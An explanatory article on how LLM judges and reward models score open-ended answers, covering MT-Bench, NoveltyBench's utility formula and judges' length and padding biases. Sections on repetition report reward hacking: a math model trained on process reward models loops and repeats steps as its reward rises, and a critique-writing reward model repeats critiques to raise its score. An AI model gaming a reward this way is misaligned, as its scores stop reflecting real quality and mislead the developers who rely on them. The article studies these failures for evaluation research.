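# When automated scores disagree with answer quality: the validity of utility metrics judged by language models

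## How an answer is turned into a score

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. When each prompt has one right answer, as in a multiple-choice test, the rule can be a simple lookup. But many prompts are open-ended, such as a request for a riddle, a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation, and have too many acceptable answers to list. For these prompts, most benchmarks now use a second model to score the answers. It is either an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers, or a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to give any answer a single number. Some benchmarks turn the result into a *utility score*, a number meant to express how useful an answer, or a set of answers, is to a user.

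An automated score can overrate a poor answer, for instance when the answer repeats itself and the scorer treats the extra length as thoroughness. It can also underrate a good answer, for instance when the scorer has no way to recognize that the answer is correct. Either error can arise at any step between the prompt and the published ranking of models.

### From prompt to ranking

Those steps are easiest to follow in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One of its prompts is a request for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, and the model under test writes one. A script pastes the prompt and the post into a template and sends the result to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, with instructions to write a short explanation and then a rating from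 1 to 10 in double square brackets. The brackets let the script extract the number. The second turn is a request to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A, and GPT-4 produces another rating.

Eighty questions with two turns each yield 160 ratings. Their average is the model's score, and models are ranked by this score. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation, scored 2.61. Vicuna-13B, a version of it that the same group had fine-tuned on chat transcripts, scored 6.39. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and GPT-4, which was also the judge, scored 8.99. The Hawaii post contributes only one of the 160 ratings in an average, and readers can't tell from the ranking whether it deserved its rating.

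### Why model scorers replaced word counting

Older metrics compare an answer's words with those of a *reference answer*, a stored answer that the scorer treats as correct. BLEU, which came from machine translation, computes the share of an answer's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and lowers the result for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, used mostly for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. Both methods penalize correct answers that are worded differently, as the survey *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (2024) points out. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.18 between ROUGE and the ratings, where 1 means both rank the summaries in the same order and 0 means no relation. Zheng and colleagues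 considered both metrics ineffective for open-ended questions, most of which have no reference answer.

That verdict was somewhat too harsh. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on 889 prompts from real chatbot users, each with two answers and a human vote for the better one. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU picked the human favorite 74.2% of the time, a few points below a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters. Always picking the longer answer matched the human vote 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, so much of its accuracy depends on the references. Strong references for open-ended prompts now come mostly from language models, so even BLEU usually relies on a model for its standard of quality, though the model writes the references instead of rating the answers.

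### How an LLM judge works

In *pointwise* scoring, the judge receives one answer and outputs a number, as with the Hawaii post. In *pairwise* scoring, it receives two answers to the same prompt and outputs which one is better, or a tie. MT-Bench's pairwise template includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, though a judge may not follow them. One reason to choose pointwise scoring is that it requires fewer judgments. Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 judgments per prompt, while scoring each model's answer separately takes 20. But Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

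A judge also needs criteria, called a *rubric*. The MT-Bench rubric is a single sentence that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Newer rubrics are often much more specific. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own list of criteria, the judge outputs yes or no for each criterion, and a weighted formula combines the verdicts into one score. As a stricter check, the paper also uses three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and takes their unanimous verdict on each criterion.

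Finally, the template can include a reference answer, which may help even when the judge can solve the problem itself. In an MT-Bench example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as judge, correctly wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 but gave the total as $295 and declared the second answer correct. When asked only the question, GPT-4 answered $280. Over ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the two answers, and added its solution to the template as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3 of 20. The reference itself can contain errors, whether a person or a model wrote it.

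Other groups had tried language models as judges before, but MT-Bench made the method standard. One reason was that existing knowledge tests barely separated chatbots from their base models. A version of Vicuna-7B fine-tuned on only about 3,000 conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against 35.2 for its base model; on MT-Bench it scored 5.95 against 2.74. The other reason was that GPT-4's choices matched human votes over 80% of the time, excluding ties, about as often as humans matched each other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces several later benchmarks to this result, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. The pointwise template in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) is still close to MT-Bench's 2023 original.

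Zheng and colleagues themselves offered a less flattering reading of the Vicuna scores, which is that a few thousand good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 favors without adding much knowledge. Users do care about style, so the jump from 2.74 to 5.95 may well reflect a real improvement, but it does not mean the model knew twice as much.

### How a reward model learns to score

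Training a reward model starts with pairs. For each prompt, developers collect two answers, and a person marks the better one. The developers then take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and answer together, the reward *r*. To connect rewards to choices they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

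Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the human choice. In this example, it is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The adjustment is larger for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, and it shrinks toward zero for pairs the model ranks correctly by a wide margin.

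The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as 2 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Training on pairs therefore cannot distinguish between them. Adding 50 to the reward for every answer about Hawaii and subtracting 50 from the reward for every answer about inflation would not change the loss. A gap of 1 corresponds to a definite probability, but a reward of 7 has no natural unit or zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, concludes that developers should test a reward model on fresh pairs, on its calibration and on its effects in use, and should not interpret the raw score as an absolute utility.

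Out of habit, researchers usually collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would give the scores for different prompts a common zero point, which the usual data leave arbitrary for each prompt.

If every model answers the same prompts and the benchmark takes a plain average of the rewards, each prompt's arbitrary offset raises or lowers all models' scores equally and the ranking stays the same. The offsets become a problem when a benchmark converts rewards into grades before averaging.

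*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure whether models can give varied answers that are also good. The team drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The raw rewards were hard for humans to interpret, so the team converted them to a scale from 1 to 10. They computed rewards for 2,400 answers to MT-Bench questions and set the conversion so that the resulting grades had the same distribution as GPT-4's grades. A 7 on NoveltyBench therefore means roughly that a reward falls where GPT-4's sevens would fall among answers to a different set of questions. A further formula combines the ten grades into one utility score and gives no credit for repeats. This score is separated from a person's original preference by a trained model, another model's grades, a conversion and a formula. In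 the final table, the small open model Gemma 2 2B has the highest score at 4.63, GPT-4o has 3.27 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest at 2.36.

The choice of scale affects LLM judges too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted all the grades to a common range. Each judge's three sets of grades nearly matched on tasks such as rating how similar two sentences are, but differed more on MT-Bench and SummEval, where quality is a matter of judgment. In a smaller comparison with twelve human raters on 150 items, judges and humans agreed most closely overall on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied by benchmark.

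Reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, taking in text and returning a number for its quality. They differ mainly in use, since developers train models with reward models and report results with metrics. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) found that the two research fields rarely cite each other, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing between them. Researchers can miss better tools as a result. On a hard test of English-to-Chinese translation, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, though it did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translation into English. Gehrmann still advises against merging the fields, because a measure that becomes a training target tends to stop being a good measure.

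### Consistent scores and correct scores

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has high *reliability*, which is how far repeated measurements give the same result, but it lacks *validity* as a measure of weight, because the evidence does not support reading its number as the person's weight. An LLM judge can also be reliable without being valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would carry no information about quality.

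A scorer whose error grows with the length of the answer gives wrong scores and can also rank answers in the wrong order, and running it again will not reveal the problem. This is worse than a bathroom scale with a constant error, which still ranks people correctly by weight.

Validity also depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and "quality" has at least three meanings in this literature. The first is what users choose. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside MT-Bench, visitors ask two anonymous models any question and vote for the answer they prefer. The second is what experts choose. For MT-Bench, the team recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students. The third is what a careful reader finds by going through the transcripts one answer at a time.

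In one MT-Bench transcript, two answers about the central dogma of molecular biology are identical, except that one lists transcription and translation twice in slightly different words. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, picked the repetitive answer as more detailed. A user in a hurry might have voted the same way, missing the repetition that a careful reader could notice. The verdict would then correctly predict the user's vote but still reward the answer that is worse to read.

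## How a utility score can reward repetition

### Repetition inside one answer

The two answers about the central dogma come from a larger test. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information. They then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges always declared a tie between identical answers, but Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 usually treated a paraphrase as extra content.

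Those judges date from 2023, and tests of newer ones give mixed results. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages, appended repeated sentences, and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, compare each padded answer with its original. It used two levels of padding and showed each pair in both orders, for 40 judgments per language. The judge preferred the padded version 3 times in English, 10 in Hindi, and 7 each in Arabic and Swahili. The test was mild because the paper's formula adds only one sentence at either level. The counts also leave out ties, where the judge also failed to penalize the padding. With only ten source answers per language, the gap between English and Hindi may well be due to chance.

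*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested larger judges with heavier padding. In each of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer by 12 points. The expansions used various kinds of filler, not only repetition, so the result partly reflects a general preference for length. Some judges evidently resist padding, but a benchmark designer can't assume that a recent or large one will. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges do poorly at assessing redundancy in summaries of clinical documents.

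A weakness that causes a few wrong verdicts in a fixed test can become much more serious when developers train a model on the scores, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Linking Process to Outcome*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. With two existing ones, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions grew long and repetitive.

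To measure the repetition, the team counted sequences of two and three words:

Repetition-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

Their *repeat score* is the larger of Repetition-2 and Repetition-3. Suppose an answer consists of the phrase "solve the first nine terms" written ten times. Its 50 words form 49 two-word sequences, but only 5 are distinct, so Repetition-2 is 1 − 5/49, or about 0.90. Ordinary prose also scores above zero, since pairs such as "of the" recur in any long text. Under the two existing reward models, the score rose almost to its maximum of 1.

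In one of the team's examples, the model had to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The model correctly worked out that the middle term is 9, which left only the multiplication 9 × 9 = 81. It wrote 9 × 99 instead, started over, and ended in a loop of lines such as "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and, finally, "Let9".

Zhang, Shan and colleagues argue that most process reward models reward repetition because they score each step in isolation, so a correct step scores just as well the second time. If each step gets 0.9 and training adds up the rewards, a 20-step solution gets 18, and repeating all 20 steps brings the total to 36. The team's alternative, *Conditional Reward Modeling*, gives each step a reward of log(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that the reasoning goes wrong at this step if all the earlier steps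 were right. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so an extra step can never raise the total. With h at 0.1, 20 steps get about −2.1 and 40 steps about −4.2. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct.

Training with these rewards remained stable and produced 77.8% accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the existing reward models. The negative sign cannot fully explain these results, because when the team made the older models' step scores negative by taking their logarithms, solutions became much shorter and accuracy stayed at 71.4%.

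Models that score answers can also learn to repeat themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that writes critiques of answers and was rewarded in training when its critiques resembled those of human reviewers. The first similarity measure was recall, the share of the human reviewers' points that the model's critiques covered. Extra critiques did not lower the score, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes unmatched points, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt used to compare critiques, to check first for repeated arguments.

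### The same answer ten times

A pointwise scorer can detect repetition within an answer but not across answers, because it scores each answer separately. If a model gives the same answer to the same prompt ten times, and that answer deserves a 9, the average is 9, just as it would be for ten different answers that each deserve a 9.

Averaging scores favors repetition. Suppose a model can write one answer worth 9 and another worth 8. Alternating between them yields an average of 8.5, while always giving the first yields 9. Pairwise scoring also fails to detect repetition, because the judge compares a model's answer with another model's rather than with its own earlier ones.

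Most benchmarks never encounter repeated answers, because they evaluate only one answer per prompt. NoveltyBench (Zhang et al.) looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated this way. But a user who asks for another suggestion may get the same one again. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to get in 2023. For a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, it suggested the names "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" (twice), "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". Each is a good name, so a scorer that rates them one at a time has no basis for lowering any of their scores.

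### How NoveltyBench counts different answers

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The team wrote 100 of them, in four groups: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing, and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The team sampled the ten answers to each prompt independently, so the model had no access to its earlier answers.

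The team treats two answers as repeats if they are *functionally equivalent*, meaning that a user who has seen one would probably not benefit from seeing the other. Word overlap is a poor guide to this. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as equivalent, even if they share few sentences. "You rolled a 14" and "You rolled a 17" share almost every word but are not equivalent, because they report different rolls.

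Team members labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this criterion. They used 1,000 pairs to fine-tune DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, and held back 100 to test it. The fine-tuned DeBERTa did better than BLEU, ROUGE and fine-tuned versions of two OpenAI models.

The paper reports its accuracy on 100 pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix, both with an F1 score of 0.811. The 71% is probably a misprint, because it can't produce that F1 score. F1 is 2T / (2T + E), where T is the number of pairs correctly labeled as equivalent and E is the number of errors. At 79% accuracy there are 21 errors, and T = 45 gives 90/111, which rounds to 0.811. At 71% there are 29 errors, and F1 is 0.810 when T = 62 and 0.813 when T = 63. Even the 79% comes from a small sample, and it is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 86%.

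The classifier compares only two answers at a time, so the benchmark sorts the ten answers to a prompt into groups one by one. The first answer starts a group. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that produces a match, or starts a new group if none does. The final number of groups is the model's *distinct* score for that prompt.

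The random choice matters because the classifier's matches may not be transitive. Suppose it matches "Silver Mist" with "Luna Mist", and "Luna Mist" with "Luna Cascade", but not "Silver Mist" with "Luna Cascade". If the answers arrive in the order "Silver Mist", "Luna Mist", "Luna Cascade", the first two form a group, and the program compares the third with a randomly drawn member of it. The three answers count as one distinct name if the program draws "Luna Mist" and two if it draws "Silver Mist", with equal probability.

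Errors also accumulate over the ten answers. If a classifier were wrong in 20% of comparisons, independently each time, ten rewordings of a single answer would form about 2.0 groups on average instead of 1. Ten truly different answers would form only about 5.5 groups instead of 10, because a later answer faces many comparisons and one false match is enough to lose it. The errors would therefore raise the count of distinct answers for repetitive models and lower it for varied ones. The rate of false matches must be below 20% for at least one model, Llama 3.2 1B, because it averaged 6.74 distinct answers, more than 5.5. Lower error rates would still bias the counts in the same direction.

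### From distinct answers to utility

A count of distinct answers ignores quality, so a model could get a high count by writing ten different nonsensical answers. The converted Skywork grades are meant to account for quality. But the conversion matches only the overall distribution of GPT-4's grades, so even a reward model that ranked the answers at random would produce a realistic-looking spread. Evidence that the grades are right has to come from elsewhere, and the team chose Skywork because it was among the best models on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

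The last step combines the grades with the groups. It relies on a simple model of a user, borrowed from research on search engines, who reads one answer and then either asks for another, with probability p, or stops. The team calls p the user's *patience* and sets it to 0.8. All users read the first answer, 80% read the second, 64% the third, and about 13% the tenth. Utility for k answers is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

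where the sum runs over the answers i = 1 to k, u_i is the grade of answer i, and new_i is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction in front scales the result so that ten different answers with a grade of 10 score exactly 10. With p = 0.8 and k = 10 the fraction is 0.224, which is the weight of the first answer. The second has a weight of 0.179, the third 0.143, and the tenth 0.030. Some cases show how the formula behaves:

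| Ten answers to one prompt | Utility |
|---|---|
| Ten different answers, all of quality 10 | 10.00 |
| Ten different answers, all of quality 2 | 2.00 |
| One answer of quality 10, given ten times | 2.24 |
| The same, but the classifier wrongly calls the second answer new | 4.03 |
| The same, but the classifier wrongly calls the tenth answer new | 2.54 |
| Ten versions of one answer, the first of quality 3 and the rest of quality 10 | 0.67 |

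With the assumed patience p set to 0.8, one excellent answer repeated ten times still scores higher (2.24) than ten different poor ones (2.00). That may be right, since a user might prefer one good riddle to ten bad ones. But the order depends on p. At p = 0.85, the repeated answer scores 1.87, while the ten poor ones still score 2.00. The team did not measure how often real users ask for another answer, so there is no particular reason to trust 0.8 over 0.85.

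A single mistake by the classifier has a large effect if it comes early. If the classifier labels the second answer new when it only repeats the first, utility rises from 2.24 to 4.03. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published results is 0.91. With the hypothetical 20% error rate from above, ten rewordings of a perfect answer would score about 3.3 on average. A utility score designed to penalize repetition can therefore reward a model that rewords the same idea each time, because the classifier has more chances to mistake rewordings for new answers than verbatim repeats.

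Averaging over 1,100 prompts removes most of the random error, but not consistent error. For example, if the classifier tended to treat longer rewordings as new, a wordy model would get inflated scores on prompt after prompt.

The last row of the table shows an error in the opposite direction. The formula counts only the first answer in a group, so a much better later version adds nothing to the score, even though a user who reads on would benefit from it.

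Repetition within an answer can also affect the utility score. The classifier compares whole answers with each other and does not check for repetition within them, so only the reward model can penalize padding. If the reward model gives padded answers higher grades, the formula uses those grades directly.

### What the published scores can and can't show

The team attributes the higher score of Google's Gemma 2 2B (4.63, against 3.27 for GPT-4o) to diversity. Gemma 2 2B gave an average of 5.66 distinct answers out of ten, against 2.88 for GPT-4o. The team recalculated the utility of the open models at different levels of patience. At zero patience, when only the first answer counts, larger models outscored smaller ones from the same family. As patience rose, the larger models' scores fell faster.

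Diversity alone is not enough for a high score. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of all 20 models but a utility of only 2.81, so its answers must have had low grades. Those grades come from the Skywork reward model, which is built on Gemma 2, the same family that leads the table.

A reward model might favor text that resembles what its own base model would write. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. A rough check is to compare Gemma 2 models with others that gave a similar number of distinct answers:

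| Gemma 2 model | Distinct | Utility | Comparison model | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 | GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |

The Gemma model has the higher utility in every row, by at least half a point. The middle row is the most informative because the two models are almost equal in diversity there. Each new answer after the first adds at most 1.79 points, so 0.05 extra distinct answers could account for less than 0.1 of the 0.54-point gap. The rest must come from higher grades or from new answers appearing earlier in the sequence, where they count for more.

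Higher grades could mean that the reward model favors models related to it, or that Gemma 2 9B writes answers people like better than those of a model 45 times its size. The second explanation is conceivable, since Google tuned Gemma 2 for conversation and many of the prompts ask for short creative pieces. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 2.81 distinct answers and a utility of 3.17, does no better than GPT-4o, so the advantage doesn't extend to all of Google's models, though this is only a small clue. Separating the two explanations would require grading the same answers with a reward model built on a different base, or having people grade a sample.

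The team's explanation, diversity, holds up better within the Gemma family. Utility falls from 4.63 to 3.93 to 3.77 as model size increases, and the number of distinct answers also falls. A bias toward Gemma would presumably help all three models, so diversity is the natural explanation for that order. However, it doesn't explain why Gemma models score higher than equally varied models from other companies.

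Eight of the paper's authors answered each of the 100 handwritten prompts, and the team compared their answers with eight answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. With ordinary sampling, the models' answers varied less than the people's. Rewording the prompt, or asking for unique answers in the system prompt, helped only a little. When the team kept all earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the people in diversity, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility scores than the people.

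The team attributes the models' higher scores to added diversity. That explains why the models scored higher than before, but it explains less well why they outscored the people, whose answers were about equally varied. If the number of distinct answers was about the same, the difference in scores must come mostly from the grades.

The human answers were very short. For the filly, the authors suggested names such as "Jumpy", "Oolong", "Tony" and "Greg". For the best car of 2023, most gave only a make and model, and one named a 2025 Rivian. GPT-4o explained its suggestions in a sentence or two, for example by saying that "Silver Mist" evokes the horse's coat. A reward model trained on preferences between chatbot answers may well score a bare name lower, because of the same bias toward length that appears in padding tests, even though a user who only wanted a name might be just as happy with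 it. The paper did not test this explanation either.

### Later results with the same metric

Two later papers used NoveltyBench on new methods, and both show how much the utility score depends on its grader. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tested a prompt that tells a model to write a random string first and then use it to choose its answer. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1 on the 100 handwritten prompts and took eight answers per prompt instead of ten. (With eight answers, the first has a weight of 0.240, so one perfect answer repeated throughout would score 2.40 instead of 2.24, and their scores are not directly comparable with the original table.)

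The random string led to 6.19 distinct answers on average. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes a model's word choices more random, led to 5.57. Yet the random string had slightly lower utility, at 5.92 against 6.03. For prompts that ask for a name, the two methods tied at 7.57 distinct answers out of eight, but the random string scored 6.62 in utility and the higher temperature scored 7.75. The counts were equal and there were almost no repeats to affect the timing, so nearly all of the 1.13-point difference must come from the grades.

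One possible reason is that names assembled from random letters are often worse. Another is that the reward model gives low grades to unusual names that some users would enjoy. The utility score combines novelty and quality in one number, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reading a few dozen of the names would probably show which one is right.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which two graders disagree. The team trained open models on people's responses to psychological tests of creativity. They trained one version only to imitate good responses, and trained others further to favor novel, diverse or surprising ones. On the team's own test prompts, a reward model they had trained on human creativity ratings gave the imitation model the lowest quality score of all. On NoveltyBench, with its standard quality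 metric, the same model beat existing chat models by a large margin and the team's further-trained models by a smaller one. The researchers call this result surprising.

The two tests used different prompts, so the reversal doesn't prove that either grader was wrong. Overlap between training and testing is also unlikely to explain the reversal. Some of the team's more elaborate models were trained on quality scores from the same Skywork reward model that NoveltyBench uses, which should have favored them over the imitation model. In 320 blind comparisons, people strongly preferred the more elaborate models to the imitation model, as did the team's own reward model. However, these comparisons covered only one sentence-completion task, and people were asked which answer was more creative, not which was more useful.

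### When a repeated answer is the right one

The method assumes that a user who asks again wants something new. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not establish how much variety users want. Variety is obviously needed for a roll of a die, but less obviously for a car recommendation. A person asked several times for the best car will probably give the same answer each time, while a group of people will name many different cars, and a model could reasonably imitate either. Zhang and colleagues add that users depend on consistent answers in medicine and law, though a consistent model may also impose a single view on everyone who asks.

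The way the team selected prompts makes this a practical concern. To find the 1,000 prompts from real users, they had GPT-4o select those that allow several valid answers, whether or not the user wanted more than one. GPT-4o's choices matched the team's labels on 85% of 100 hand-labeled prompts. The selected prompts include "How can I learn to code?" and a request to introduce "audit" as a research method in social science. A student who made the second request would lose nothing by getting the same clear explanation twice, but a model that gives it ten times scores at most 2.24.

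Even with the die, the formula does not quite reward the right behavior. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die show about eight different numbers on average, because some numbers come up more than once. The eight human authors also repeated a number, rolling two 20s. A model that imitated the die perfectly and received a 10 for every roll would average a utility of about 8.7. To reach 10, it would have to avoid repeating a number, which a fair die does not do.

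## What judges and reward models respond to besides quality

The human answers on NoveltyBench may have received low grades because of their length, style or quality, since they differed from the models' answers in several ways. To separate such causes, researchers change one feature of an answer while keeping the content the same, and measure how much the score changes.

### Changing one feature at a time

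Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two older LLM judges and five from 2026. Each test starts with a pair of answers, one of them labeled as better. The judge picks one, the researchers make a single change, and the judge picks again. They might swap the order of the two answers, pad one with redundant sentences, or rewrite one in an angry, sad, fearful or cheerful tone.

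A judge can also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, so the team measured how often this happens and subtracted that rate from the rate of changes after a swap. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts after a swap and 10 of 100 when the prompt is repeated unchanged, the excess is 16 of 100.

It also matters which answer the researchers pad. A judge that dislikes padding will reject a padded worse answer, which is the correct verdict anyway. Its dislike only becomes visible when the better answer has the padding. The table gives the approximate excess per 100 verdicts in three of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues:

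| Judge | Answers swapped | Better answer padded | One answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 10 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 34 |

A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may change more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a model rewrite each answer twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it again. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. They also had three people vote on each of 100 pairs per feature, because a preference that people share is not obviously a fault. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts only pairs that the judge got right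 before the change, so that ordinary errors don't look like bias.

### Length

Longer answers are often more thorough, so people comparing answers often choose the longer one, and a scorer trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. To try to separate length from thoroughness, Soumik tested judges on the padded pairs and on 25 pairs of a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time, so Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favored padding, could also detect completeness. A judge's preference for long answers can therefore be partly justified and partly a bias.

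The 2026 judges in the table, unlike older ones, tend to penalize padding. Padding the worse answer changed about 16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain, but no more than about 3 for any 2026 judge. With the 2026 judges, the better answer lost 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 when padded. Readers would usually want padding penalized, though these judges may overdo it. In one pair, the rival to the padded answer explains the price of a pen in slang and calls the reader "dude".

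Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) for all 21 judges they tested with a single pairwise rubric. Those judges included Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two that favored padding most in Soumik's test. The results probably differ because Soumik's padded pairs were equal in content, so length could decide the verdict, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which often differ in quality.

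Lukassen and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They also tested *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. In most tests, the change reversed 30% of verdicts when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% when the probability was above 0.9. A bias that rarely affects the choice between a good and a bad answer could therefore have a large effect on comparisons of two strong models.

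Scorers also differ in length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three models but not in a Skywork model. The Skywork result makes length a less likely reason for the low grades of the human answers on NoveltyBench, although Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data often disagreed with people about length.

### Subtracting the effect of length

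A benchmark can try to correct biased scores afterward instead of looking for an unbiased judge. On each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

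Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's preferences:

P(model preferred) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and I adjusts for how hard the instruction is. The middle term accounts for length. In it, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a long answer even longer adds little.

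The team first estimated each instruction's difficulty from all the models' results, and fitted the other values separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability for each instruction and averaged the results.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so M and I are zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 1. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the formula gives a win rate of 68%, compared with 50% without the length term.

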